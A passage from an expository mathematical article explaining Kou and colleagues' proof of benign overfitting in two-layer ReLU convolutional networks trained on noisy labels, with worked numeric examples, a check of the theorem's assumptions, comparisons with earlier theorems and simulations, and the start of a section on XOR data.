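A filter that starts out active on the noise patch of an example with a matching label stays active on it. In one step, the example's own patch raises the filter's response to $\xi_i$ by an amount proportional to $g_i\|\xi_i\|^2 \approx g_i\sigma_p^2 d$. The other examples also change this response, because their noise patches aren't exactly perpendicular to $\xi_i$. Each of their inner products with $\xi_i$ is only about $\sigma_p^2\sqrt d$ in size, up to a logarithmic factor, but there are $n - 1$ of them, and in the worst case they all lower the response. If the $g$'s of different examples are within a constant factor of each other,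 the increase is larger than the total decrease when $d$ exceeds a constant times $n\sqrt d$, which means $d$ exceeds a constant times $n^2$.

Suppose $n = 100$, $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma_p = 1$ and the $g$'s are equal. The example's own noise patch $\xi_i$ then contributes 1,000,000 units, and the other noise patches typically contribute 1,000 each. Even if all the others had the opposite sign, they would subtract only about 100,000. The signal patches also overlap with $\xi_i$, but with $\|\mu\| = 30$ each contributes only about 30.

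At random initialisation, each filter is active on about half of all noise patches. With high probability, at least $0.4m$ filters of the matching sign are active on any given example's noise patch, and each filter is active on the noise patches of at least $n/8$ examples with a matching label. Because active filters stay active, these minimums hold throughout the period the theorem covers.

The signal needs no such argument, because about half of the examples update $\gamma$ at every step. A positive filter with a positive response to $\mu$ is active on the signal patches of one class. If its response to $\mu$ is negative, it is active on those of the other class, which contain $-\mu$. Correctly labelled examples of that class lower the filter's response to $-\mu$, which also moves the filter towards $\mu$, so a filter that starts out pointing away from $\mu$ turns around.

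Suppose for a moment that all $g$'s are equal. In one step, $\gamma$ then grows in proportion to $\|\mu\|^2 \cdot (1-2p)\,n/2$, and the sum of the filter's noise coefficients grows in proportion to $\sigma_p^2 d \cdot n/4$. Both start at zero, so their ratio stays the same:

$$\gamma_{j,r} \approx 2(1-2p)\,\text{SNR}^2\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\rho_{j,r,i}$$

In this idealised case, flipped labels slow signal learning by the modest factor $1-2p$. The actual proof allows the $g$'s to differ by a constant factor, so it establishes the ratio $\text{SNR}^2$ only up to constants, but it does so for every filter at every step. Longer training increases all the coefficients without making the signal more or less prominent relative to the memorised noise.

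Cao and colleagues could track only the largest signal coefficient and the largest noise coefficient, because with a powered ReLU a few filters eventually dominate the network's output. Take two filters whose responses to the signal start at 0.01 and 0.02, and hold the $g$'s constant. With the cubed ReLU, the slope is $3z^2$, so the second filter initially learns four times as fast. When its response reaches 1, the first filter's response is still only about 0.02. With a plain ReLU, both filters learn at the same speed, and when one reaches 1 the other is at 0.99. Because no few filters dominate, bounding the largest coefficient doesn't determine how the whole network behaves, and Kou and colleagues have to control all of the coefficients.

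### Why correct labels outweigh flipped ones

Both parts of the argument so far assumed that the $g$'s stay within a constant factor of each other. Kou and colleagues call this the "automatic balance" of the updates. They credit the strategy of bounding the ratios between the $g$'s to Chatterji and Long's work on linear classifiers. Frei and colleagues had extended it to networks, but their version needs a smooth activation.

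For large margins, $g_i$ is close to $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so it's enough to show that any two margins differ by at most a constant. In the regime of the theorem, an example's margin comes almost entirely from its own memorised noise. Write

$$\bar\rho_i = \frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\rho_{y_i,r,i}$$

for the average noise coefficient of example $i$ over the filters that match its label. The signal adds little to the margin, since $\gamma$ is about $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ and the theorem assumes that this is small. The filters of the opposite sign subtract at most 0.5. Adding up all the errors, Kou and colleagues find that the difference between the margins of examples $i$ and $k$ is within 1.75 of $\bar\rho_i - \bar\rho_k$.

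They then show that $\bar\rho_i - \bar\rho_k$ never exceeds 3.25. Suppose this has held up to now, and consider the next step.

- If the gap is at most 2.925 (nine tenths of 3.25), one step can't push it past 3.25, because the theorem assumes a small learning rate.
- If the gap is above 2.925, example $i$'s margin is at least $2.925 - 1.75 \approx 1.17$ higher than example $k$'s. Its loss is therefore flatter, with $g_i$ at most about $0.38\,g_k$. Example $i$ may have more active filters, but at most 2.5 times as many ($m$ against $0.4m$). Since $2.5 \times 0.38 = 0.95$ is below 1 and the two noise patches are almost equally long, $\bar\rho_k$ now grows faster than $\bar\rho_i$, and the gap shrinks.

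(The numbers differ a little from the published ones. Kou and colleagues use $e^{-1.17} \approx 0.31$ in place of 0.38, but for the logistic loss the ratio $g_i/g_k$ is always somewhat larger than this exponential. The value of 0.38 takes into account that example $i$'s margin must be at least about 2.2 at this point. They also state the bound for the sum of the coefficients over filters, where the argument needs the average. Neither slip affects the conclusion.)

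The network memorises all its training examples at roughly the same pace, because an example with a smaller margin has a steeper loss, which makes its margin grow faster. No two margins ever differ by more than $3.25 + 1.75 = 5$, and no two $g$'s differ by more than a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$.

The three facts depend on one another. Filters stay active only if the $g$'s are balanced, the balance argument needs at least $0.4m$ active filters per example, and both need the signal coefficients to stay small. Kou and colleagues therefore prove them together by induction on the training step. They also show that no noise coefficient exceeds $4\log T^*$, where $T^*$ is the last step covered. The loss flattens exponentially as the margins grow, so the coefficients grow only logarithmically. The effect of overlaps between noise patches grows with the coefficients, so the required dimension depends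 on $\log T^*$.

Balance settles whether $\gamma$ can fall. A filter is active on the signal patches of about $(1-p)n/2$ correctly labelled examples and $pn/2$ flipped ones. In the worst case, every flipped example has a $g$ that is $e^5$ times as large as that of every correct one. The correct labels still win if

$$1-p > e^5 p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{1}{1+e^5} \approx 0.67\%$$

The theorem only requires $p$, the probability that a label is flipped, to be below a small constant. With the constants in the proof, this is about 0.33%, or one wrong label in 300. Kou and colleagues use half the limit above to allow for random variation in the number of flipped labels.

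The limit on $p$ probably comes from the crudeness of the argument rather than the behaviour of the network. Kou and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 training examples, $d = 100$, $\|\mu\| = 5$ and $p = 0.1$, about thirty times the limit. The largest and smallest margins never differed by more than 6, and the test error still fell to 0.1, the Bayes risk. The simulation doesn't quite test the proof, which requires $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ to be small, because the value there is 5. But when $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is small, the margins hardly depend on whether a label is right, so the worst case, in which all the flipped examples have much smaller margins than all the correct ones, seems unlikely.

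When the signal is stronger, the network does fit the flipped examples later than the others. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, study the same network and training data with $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ of constant order, so the signal contributes about as much to the margins as the memorised noise does. They prove that training then has two stages. At the end of the first, the network assigns every training example to its true class, which for flipped examples contradicts the label. It memorises the flipped examples only in the second.

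In their theorem, the test error is at least half the flip rate, even though they score predictions against the true labels. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because each of their test inputs reuses the noise patch of a random training example, with new noise added. A wrong label that the network has memorised can therefore carry over to the test.

### Why the network fits every training label

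The argument for the training loss compares the weights with a reference network $W^*$, which memorises every noise patch and learns no signal at all:

$$w^*_{j,r} = w^{(0)}_{j,r} + 5\log(2/\varepsilon)\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

In the network with weights $W^*$, every filter whose sign matches example $i$'s label has a response of about $5\log(2/\varepsilon)$ to $\xi_i$. At least $0.4m$ of these filters are active in the network under training. Combining that network's pattern of active filters with the weights $W^*$ would therefore give example $i$ a margin of at least about $0.4 \times 5\log(2/\varepsilon) = 2\log(2/\varepsilon)$. The overlaps and the initial weights can reduce this margin, but at least $\log(2/\varepsilon)$ remains, which corresponds to a loss below $\varepsilon/2$.

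For a fixed pattern of active filters, the output is linear in the weights and the loss is convex. A standard calculation then shows that, from step $T_1$ onwards,

$$\|W^{(t)} - W^*\|^2 - \|W^{(t+1)} - W^*\|^2 \;\ge\; \eta\,\big(L_S(W^{(t)}) - \varepsilon\big)$$

As long as the training loss is above $\varepsilon$, every step brings the weights closer to $W^*$. At $T_1$ the squared distance is of order $mn/(\sigma_p^2 d)$, up to logarithms, and it can't fall below zero. So the loss must fall to about $\varepsilon$ within roughly $mn/(\eta\varepsilon\sigma_p^2 d)$ further steps, the number in the theorem, even if the weights never reach $W^*$.

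This reference network does not depend on the length of $\mu$. Memorising the noise patches is enough to fit every training label, so the network interpolates on both sides of the threshold.

### A worked example

Up to constants and logarithms, a filter's noise coefficient is about 1 by step $T_1$ for each example on which the filter is active. Its noise coefficients then sum to about $n$, and its signal coefficient is about $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$, up to the same factors.

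A new input has a fresh noise patch $\xi$, which the network hasn't memorised. A filter's response to it is random with standard deviation $\sigma_p\|w\|$, so the length of the filter matters. Most of this length comes from the memorised patches. They are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

$$\|w\|^2 \approx \sum_{i}\frac{\rho_i^2}{\|\xi_i\|^2} \approx \frac{n}{\sigma_p^2 d}$$

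The response to fresh noise is therefore about $\sigma_p\|w\| \approx \sqrt{n/d}$.

Take $n = 100$, $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma_p = 1$ again, and set all constants and logarithms to 1.

| Length of the signal | 30 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the signal | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Response to fresh noise | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Response to an example's own memorised noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
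| Squared ratio of signal response to fresh-noise response | 81 | 1 | 0.0625 |

With a signal of length 30, a correctly labelled training example has a margin of about $1 + 0.09 = 1.09$. A flipped example has a margin of about $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$, because the signal counts against its training label. The network fits both examples, and their $g$'s differ by only 14%. If no other differences arose, the correct labels would outweigh the flipped ones for any $p$ up to about 47%.

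A new input contains noise that the network has not memorised. The signal moves the output by 0.09 towards the true label, and the noise moves it by about 0.01 in a random direction. The noise would have to reach nine times its typical size to change the prediction, so the network is almost always right. The network has memorised every training example, and its response to a memorised patch is eleven times as large as its response to the signal, but this memorisation has almost no effect on new inputs.

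With a signal of length 5, the margins on the training examples are much the same, about 1.0025 and 0.9975. But the signal now moves the output on a new input by only 0.0025, while the noise still moves it by about 0.01. If the noise were Gaussian, the network would get the true label wrong for about 40% of new inputs.

When the signal became 6 times shorter, the response to it became 36 times smaller. A shorter $\mu$ reduces the response twice because the gradient adds a shorter vector to the filter and the new input also contains a shorter vector. The squared ratio in the last row of the table is $(n\cdot\text{SNR}^2)^2/(n/d) = n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma_p^4 d)$, which is the quantity in the theorem, so the threshold lies where the signal and the fresh noise affect the network's output on a new input equally strongly.

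### The upper bound on test error

The remaining step is to turn "typical size" into probabilities. The test error is again $p + (1-2p)\,P(\text{wrong sign})$, where $P(\text{wrong sign})$ is the probability that the sign of the network's output disagrees with the true label $\hat y$, so we only need to bound this probability.

The signal patch $\hat y\mu$ activates the filters of sign $\hat y$, which respond with about $\gamma$. The other filters have a response of about $-\gamma$ before the ReLU and output zero. So the signal patch always moves the output in the right direction. The noise patch can activate filters of both signs, but only those of sign $-\hat y$ do any harm. Kou and colleagues drop the helpful ones and ask how likely it is that

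$$\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sigma(\langle w_{-\hat y,r},\xi\rangle) \;\ge\; \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sigma(\langle w_{\hat y,r},\hat y\mu\rangle)$$

The left side is a function of a Gaussian vector, and it can't change quickly: moving $\xi$ by a distance $s$ changes it by at most $s\sum_r\|w_{-\hat y,r}\|$. For functions like this, a standard concentration inequality says that large deviations from the mean are exponentially unlikely. Let $R$ be the right side divided by $\sigma_p\sum_r\|w_{-\hat y,r}\|$, which is the ratio from the worked example. In the same units, the mean of the left side is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4$. The inequality gives, for some constant $c$,

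$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \le \exp\!\left(-c\,\Big(R - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big)^2\right)$$

provided that $R$ is above 0.4. Since $R^2$ is at least a constant times $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma_p^4 d)$, this becomes the bound in the theorem. The requirement that this quantity exceed $C_1$ makes $R$ large enough for the 0.4 not to matter.

### The lower bound on test error

For weak signals, the proof has to show that the network really does make mistakes. Write $N(\xi)$ for the contribution of the noise patch to the output, including filters of both signs, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest contribution that the signal patch can make, up to a constant. If $|N(\xi)| \ge \Gamma$, the noise patch decides the prediction. The true label is a fair coin toss that doesn't depend on $\xi$, so in this case the prediction is wrong half of the time. If $\Omega$ is the set of noise patches with $|N(\xi)| \ge \Gamma$,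 then

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \ge \tfrac12 P(\Omega)$$

It would be difficult to calculate $P(\Omega)$ directly, because $N$ is a difference between two sums of many correlated ReLUs, which might cancel. Kou and colleagues avoid this by finding a fixed vector $v$ that is very short but changes $N$ by a lot. They take a small multiple of the sum of the memorised noise patches of one class:

$$v = \lambda\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\xi_i, \qquad \lambda = C_7\,\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma_p^2 d}$$

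(or the same for the other class, if the negative filters have learned more signal), where $C_7$ is a large constant. The positive filters have memorised all of these patches, so each responds to $v$ with about $\lambda$ times the sum of its noise coefficients. Because the ratio between signal and noise is fixed, this response is about $C_7$ times the filter's signal coefficient. The negative filters barely respond to $v$.

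A shift by $v$ might still have no effect on a particular $\xi$, because a positive filter could be inactive on both $\xi$ and $\xi + v$. But a filter that is inactive on $\xi$ is active on $-\xi$. Kou and colleagues therefore consider both at once, and use the convexity of the ReLU to show that for every $\xi$

$$\big[N(\xi+v) - N(\xi)\big] + \big[N(-\xi+v) - N(-\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 4\Gamma$$

If all four values of $N$ on the left were smaller than $\Gamma$ in absolute value, the left side would be below $4\Gamma$. So for every $\xi$, at least one of the four vectors $\xi$, $-\xi$, $\xi+v$ and $-\xi+v$ lies in $\Omega$. This means that $\Omega$ and three copies of it, made by reflecting it, shifting it, and doing both, cover the whole space. Their probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a probability of 0.25 or more.

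The four probabilities are almost equal. Reflecting a set doesn't change its probability, since Gaussian noise is symmetric. Shifting a set by $v$ changes its probability by at most $\|v\|/(2\sigma_p)$, which is at most 0.03 if $v$ is no longer than $0.06\,\sigma_p$. So $P(\Omega)$ is at least $0.25 - 0.03 = 0.22$, and the network's prediction differs from the true label on at least 11% of new inputs.

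The weak-signal condition comes in through the length of $v$, which is, up to a constant factor,

$$\|v\| \approx C_7\,\sigma_p\sqrt{\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{\sigma_p^4 d}}$$

This is below $0.06\,\sigma_p$ only if the quantity under the root is far below 0.01, because $C_7$ is large. The constant $C_3$ in the theorem therefore has to be small. The proof also doesn't cover the signal of length 5 in the worked example, where the quantity is 0.0625, although the rough calculation suggests that the network fails there.

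The test error is now at least $p + 0.11\,(1-2p)$, which is at least $p + 0.1$ when $p \le 1/22$, or about 4.5%. This condition is much weaker than the one from the balance argument. But the lower bound also uses the fixed ratio between signal and noise, whose proof requires balance, so the limit of about 0.33% on $p$ applies to both halves of the theorem.

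## What the assumptions require, in numbers

The 0.33% limit on wrong labels is one of several requirements on the data, the network and the training. Kou and colleagues list them as Condition 4.1 and call them mild. The list contains a constant $C$ that must be "sufficiently large", but they don't state its value.

| Quantity | Requirement | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension, given the sample size | $d \ge C\,n^2\log(nm/\delta)\,(\log T^*)^2$ | Noise patches barely overlap, so active filters stay active |
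| Dimension, given the signal | $d \ge C\,n\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2\log(T^*)/\sigma_p^2$ | The signal adds little to the margins, so the updates stay balanced |
| Width and sample size | $m \ge C\log(n/\delta)$ and $n \ge C\log(m/\delta)$ | Every example activates enough filters, and every filter is active on enough examples |
| Signal length | $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 \ge C\sigma_p^2\log(n/\delta)$ | Chance overlaps between $\mu$ and the memorised noise don't drown out the learned signal |
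| Noise rate | $p \le 1/C$ | Correct labels outweigh flipped ones |
| Initial weights | $\sigma_0 \le 1/(C\sigma_p d/\sqrt n)$ and $\sigma_0 \le 1/(C\lVert\mu\rVert\sqrt{\log(m/\delta)})$ | The random starting weights don't dominate the trained filters |
| Learning rate | $\eta \le n/(C\sigma_p^2 d)$ and $\eta \le n^2m\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)}/(C\sigma_p^2d^{3/2})$ | A single step can't upset the balance |

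The last two assumptions are easy to meet, since whoever trains the network chooses both the initial weight scale and the learning rate. With $n = 100$, $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma_p = 1$ again, and $m = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $C = 1$, $\sigma_0$ can be at most $10^{-5}$, which gives each filter an initial length of about 0.01. Training adds about the same length, so if the random initial weights were much larger, they would produce most of a filter's response to fresh noise. The learning rate can be at most $10^{-4}$. One step at that rate raises an example's average noise coefficient by at most about 0.1, which is below the 0.325 that the balance argument allows.

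(One lemma in the proof seems to need a learning rate about $n$ times smaller, because it bounds the gradient as if all the noise patches might point the same way. They are nearly perpendicular, which makes the gradient small enough for the stated rate.)

The requirements on $n$ and $m$ look harmless because they are logarithmic, but the proof contains explicit constants, and these are large. For 100 examples, the condition $m \ge 50\log(2n/\delta)$ asks for about 500 filters of each sign. The strictest demand on the sample size comes from the wrong labels:

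$$n \ge 8\,(1+e^5)^2\log(8/\delta)$$

For $\delta = 0.01$, this is 1.2 million examples. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events, to rule out training sets with many more flipped labels than expected. A sharper bound would reduce the requirement to around 10,000 examples. It couldn't make $n = 100$ an interesting case, though, because with $p$ at its limit of 0.33%, about 72% of training sets of that size contain no flipped labels and so have no label noise to overfit.

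### The signal can be too strong for the theorem

The second requirement on the dimension is also a ceiling on the signal. Dividing by $d$ turns it into

$$n\cdot\text{SNR}^2 \le \frac{1}{C\log T^*}$$

Without the constant and the logarithm, this means $\|\mu\| \le \sigma_p\sqrt{d/n}$, an upper bound of 100 in the example. The network predicts well once $n\|\mu\|^4$ exceeds $\sigma_p^4 d$, or $\|\mu\| \ge \sigma_p(d/n)^{1/4}$, a lower bound of 10. So the theorem establishes benign overfitting for signals of length 10 to 100 when the noise has length 1,000. The harmful half of the theorem covers signals of length 3 to 10, because the requirement on the signal length rules out signals shorter than about 3.

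The benign window spans a factor of $(d/n)^{1/4}$, so it widens slowly as $d$ grows. With $n$ fixed, widening it from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 would require inputs with 10,000 times as many coordinates.

A stronger signal probably doesn't make the network predict worse. The ceiling on signal strength exists because the proof treats the margins as almost pure memorised noise. Suppose the signal is strong and contributes a large amount $s$ to the output. To fit an example with a flipped label, the network must respond to that example's noise patch with more than $s$. About $pn$ examples have flipped labels, and their effects mostly cancel on a new input, leaving a disturbance of about $s\sqrt{pn/d}$. With $p = 0.1$ in the running example, that is about 0.3% of $s$. On this rough calculation, the overfitting stays benign well above the ceiling.

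However, the formula for the test error has to change at the ceiling. Even filters that point exactly along $\mu$ have an error of roughly $\exp(-\|\mu\|^2/(2\sigma_p^2))$, no matter how many examples the network is trained on. At the ceiling, the theorem's quantity $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma_p^4 d)$ equals $\|\mu\|^2/\sigma_p^2$ (both are 10,000 in the example). If the theorem's bound continued far beyond this point, it would fall below the error of perfectly aligned filters.

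The same change occurs when signal and noise share a vector. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* notes that the exponent in Giraud and Verzelen's lower bound is, up to constants, the smaller of $\|\mu\|^2$ and $n\|\mu\|^4/d$ (with $\sigma_p = 1$). *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* assumes that $d$ is at least a constant times $n\|\mu\|^2$, which makes the second expression the smaller one.

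### How many dimensions the theorem needs

With $n = 100$, the square of $n$ is 10,000, so a million dimensions look like plenty. The logarithms change that. To guarantee interpolation, set the target loss to $1/(4n) = 0.0025$. At the largest permitted learning rate, training then takes about 4,000 steps, even if we ignore the logarithms hidden in the theorem's step count. That makes $\log T^*$ about 8.3, and $\log(nm/\delta)$ is about 11.5, so the requirement becomes

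$$d \ge 10{,}000 \times 11.5 \times 8.3^2 \approx 8{,}000{,}000$$

The running example's dimension is therefore too small by a factor of eight, even with $C = 1$. Raising it to $d = 10{,}000{,}000$ meets the requirement. The noise then has length 3,160, and the benign window runs from about 18 to 110 (the logarithm lowers the upper limit).

The proof needs a far larger $C$. At one point it assumes that

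$$5\,n\sqrt{\frac{\log(6n^2/\delta)}{d}}\cdot 4\log T^* \le \frac{1}{12}$$

This keeps the accidental overlaps from changing any filter's response by more than a small amount. Solving for $d$ gives a factor of 57,600 in front of $n^2$ and the logarithms, and 100 examples require a dimension of about $6\times10^{11}$. The proof also needs more than 100 examples. If we keep all the explicit constants and start from 1.2 million examples, each input needs roughly $10^{21}$ coordinates.

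The theorem describes how the quantities scale, and Kou and colleagues didn't try to make its constants small, so these figures aren't predictions about real networks. But the scaling is demanding too. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem would require a dimension of 50,000 squared, or 2.5 billion, which is about 800,000 times larger than CIFAR-10's.

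The $n^2$ comes from the worst case, in which all the overlaps between noise patches have the same sign. If their signs were random, the total disturbance would be about $\sqrt{n/d}$ instead of $n/\sqrt d$, and it would be small when $d$ is much larger than $n$. This suggests that the true requirement is closer to $n$ than to $n^2$, but it is hard to prove because the signs aren't independent of the training process.

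### Comparison with the earlier theorems

In an appendix, Kou and colleagues compare their conditions with those of two earlier papers. The table below combines the two comparisons and omits constants and logarithms. It uses $q = 3$ for the powered ReLU of Cao and colleagues.

| | Frei and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension at least | $n^2$ and $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ | $m^4n^4$ | $n^2$ and $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma_p^2$ |
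| Number of filters | any | limited by the dimension | at least logarithmic in $n$ |
| Minimum signal length | about 1 | none stated | about $\sigma_p$ |
| Noise rate | small constant | zero | small constant |
| Learning rate at most | $1/d^2$ | $1/(\sigma_p^2d)$ and $1/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ | $n/(\sigma_p^2d)$ and $n^2m/(\sigma_p^2d^{3/2})$ |
| Initial weights | at most $\eta/\sqrt{md}$ | between a lower and an upper limit | at most $\sqrt n/(\sigma_p d)$ and $1/\lVert\mu\rVert$ |

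Kou and colleagues improve on Frei and colleagues mostly in the training settings. For a million dimensions and ten filters, the theorem of Frei and colleagues needs a learning rate of at most $10^{-12}$ and initial weights of about $3\times10^{-16}$. The theorem of Kou and colleagues allows a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and initial weights of $10^{-5}$. The two networks scale their second layers differently, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. The older proof uses extremely small weights because it relies on the first gradient step outweighing the initialisation.

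The older theorem is less restrictive in other respects. It holds even for a network with a single neuron and, unlike the 2023 theorem, sets no limit on training time. The dimension requirements are otherwise the same, including the upper bound on the signal.

The difference from Cao and colleagues is much larger. Doubling the number of filters multiplies their required dimension by 16. The reason lies in the initial weights. With a powered ReLU, a filter that starts near zero learns extremely slowly, so the proof can't let the weights be too small. They can't be too large either, and for weak signals the limits are

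$$\frac{n}{\sigma_p d} \;\le\; \sigma_0 \;\le\; \frac{1}{m^2\,n\,\sigma_p\sqrt d}$$

A $\sigma_0$ can satisfy both conditions only if $\sqrt d \ge m^2n^2$, which is the requirement $d \ge m^4n^4$. The plain ReLU doesn't have this slow start, so it needs no lower limit on the initial weights.

In the older theorem, the exponents in the required dimension grow without limit as $q$ approaches 2. At $q = 2.5$ the required dimension is already $m^8n^6$, or $10^{20}$ for 100 examples and ten filters. Lowering $q$ towards 2 therefore doesn't bring the theorem closer to covering the ReLU, so Kou and colleagues needed a different argument.

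Cao and colleagues need no minimum for the signal because their noise is exactly perpendicular to $\mu$, so memorised noise patches can't affect a filter's response to the signal.

### The simulations

Kou and colleagues also trained the network on synthetic data from their data model. They used 20 training examples, a noise rate of 0.1, noise with $\sigma_p = 1$, and ten filters of each sign. They trained for 100 steps of full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. They varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11, and estimated the test error for each combination from 1,000 new inputs.

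They report that this training brings the loss below 0.01 in every setting. With 20 examples, that is low enough to guarantee interpolation, so the networks differ only in how well they predict new examples. A heatmap shows the test error for each combination of dimension and signal length, and a second version shows whether each error is above or below 0.2, which is $p + 0.1$, the lower bound in the weak-signal half of the theorem.

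The heatmap supports the existence of two regimes but only weakly tests the threshold formula. According to the theorem, the signal needed for good prediction grows like $d^{1/4}$, so it should rise by a factor of 1.8 between $d = 100$ and $d = 1{,}100$. Cube-root growth would give a factor of 2.2, which would be hard to distinguish from 1.8 on this grid. The experiment also doesn't test how the threshold depends on the number of examples, because $n$ is always 20.

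Kou and colleagues plot training from start to finish for one setting, $\|\mu\| = 5$ and $d = 100$. This is the run described in the discussion of the proof, in which the test error fell to the Bayes risk and the margins stayed within 6 of each other. They estimate the test error from 1,000 test inputs, with a standard error of about 0.01.

This run violates Condition 4.1 even with $C = 1$ and the logarithmic factors dropped. The dimension is 100, but it should be at least $n^2 = 400$ and at least $n\|\mu\|^2 = 500$. Missing the second bound means that the signal is stronger than the theorem allows. The noise rate is also too high.

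The rest of the grid doesn't qualify either:

- **Dimension:** With the logarithms restored and $C = 1$, 20 examples and 100 training steps require about 84,000 dimensions. The largest simulated dimension is 1,100.
- **Filters:** An example should activate at least four of the ten filters that match its label. With random initial weights, about 17% of examples activate fewer.
- **Learning rate:** A rate of 0.1 is small enough only up to $d = 200$.
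- **Initial weights:** Kou and colleagues used the default of PyTorch, a standard software library. For a filter with $d$ inputs, this gives a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3d}$, which exceeds the limit by a factor of 1.3 at $d = 100$ and 4 at $d = 1{,}100$.

So the simulations fall outside the range where the theorem applies. They don't test the theorem, but they suggest that benign overfitting extends well beyond that range. The highlighted run supports the rough calculation above, in which the upper limit on signal strength comes from the proof and not from the network.

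A laptop could run a test much closer to the theorem's range. With 20 examples, 200,000 dimensions and a suitably small learning rate, the test would meet every requirement except the one on the noise rate, at least for $C = 1$. Meeting that one too is harder, because at $p = 0.33\%$ a training set needs about 1,000 examples to contain three wrong labels, and the required dimension is then around 1.5 billion. The training data alone would take up some 6 terabytes.

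### What later work changed

Later papers removed or weakened many of the assumptions, usually one at a time. Meng, Zou and Cao replaced the labelling rule with an XOR-type rule, for which the best possible classifier isn't linear. Other papers reduced the required dimension from $n^2$ to a multiple of $n$, let the noise rate differ between classes, changed the training procedure, or trained the second layer along with the first.

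Papers that relaxed one assumption often tightened another. Zhu, Liu and Chrysos (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* that deep ReLU networks can reach Bayes-optimal test error with nearly zero training error, but only in the lazy regime and for well-separated data. Kou and colleagues had named deep networks outside that regime as an important next step.

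Some assumptions have mostly stayed the same. The inputs are usually synthetic, combining a few fixed signal vectors with random noise, and usually have at least about as many dimensions as there are training examples. Small initial weights are also common. The constants needed to locate the threshold for a particular dataset are still mostly unknown.

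## Labels that no linear classifier can predict: XOR data

A linear classifier is enough for the 2023 data model. The well-chosen network described earlier, with filters $c\mu$ and $-c\mu$, computes a linear function of its input. One could therefore object that the theorem doesn't show a network doing anything a linear model can't.

### The linear benchmark

Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, provide the best evidence for this objection. They studied the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest vector $w$ with $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle \ge 1$ for every training example. Gradient descent on logistic regression, a linear model with the logistic loss, converges to the direction of this vector. Their inputs have the form $\hat y\mu + \text{noise}$, with signal and noise in the same vector. If the noise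 has $\sigma_p = 1$ in every direction and $d$ is at least of order $n^2$, the test error is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{C'\,n\|\mu\|^4}{n\|\mu\|^2 + d}\right)$$

When $d$ is much larger than $n\|\mu\|^2$, the exponent is about $n\|\mu\|^4/d$, and they prove a lower bound of the same form. So the linear classifier has small error exactly when $n\|\mu\|^4$ is large compared with $d$, which is the 2023 threshold.

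Their training labels are all correct, but flipped labels don't move the threshold. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, proved that with Gaussian noise, flipped labels and $d$ much larger than $n^2$, the maximum-margin classifier's test error approaches $p$ if $\|\mu\|$ is much larger than $(d/n)^{1/4}$, and provably doesn't otherwise. The size of the excess error depends on

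$$\frac{pn}{d} + \frac{1}{\|\mu\|^2} + \frac{d}{n\|\mu\|^4}$$

up to a factor that depends on $p$. The first term doesn't shrink as the signal grows. It is the square of $\sqrt{pn/d}$, the relative disturbance that the rough calculation for strong signals gave earlier, so for linear classifiers that estimate is now a theorem.

A network can turn into a linear classifier during training. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, studied two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, the weights converge in direction to those of a network in which all neurons with the same output-weight sign are identical, and this network predicts the sign of a linear function of the input. For Gaussian inputs, it is enough for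 $d$ to be somewhat larger than $n^2$, which the benign overfitting theorems also require.

### Four signals instead of two

Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, answer the objection by changing the labelling rule. They take two perpendicular vectors $a$ and $b$ and draw the signal patch at random from four possibilities:

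| Signal patch | True label |
|---|---|
| $a+b$ | $+1$ |
| $-a-b$ | $+1$ |
| $a-b$ | $-1$ |
| $-a+b$ | $-1$ |

The label is $+1$ if $a$ and $b$ appear with the same sign and $-1$ if they don't. This is the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or") applied to the two signs. The rest of the model is the same as before, except that the noise is exactly perpendicular to $a$ and $b$. All four signals have the same length, which replaces $\|\mu\|$.

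An input $x$ and its mirror image $-x$ are equally likely and have the same label. A linear rule without an added constant predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$, so it gives $x$ and $-x$ opposite predictions and gets exactly one right. Its test accuracy is therefore exactly 50%. With a constant, a linear rule can separate one of the four signals from the other three and predict 75% of the true labels, but no more. The network has no such constants either. A linear model can still fit all the training labels when $d$ is larger than $n$, but for this data its overfitting is always harmful.

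The network can represent the XOR rule. Write $u = a+b$ and $v = a-b$, and suppose that half of the positive filters equal $cu$ and half equal $-cu$, while the negative filters equal $cv$ and $-cv$ in the same proportions. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z) = |z|$, the network's output on a signal patch $s$ is

$$\frac c2\Big(|\langle u,s\rangle| - |\langle v,s\rangle|\Big)$$

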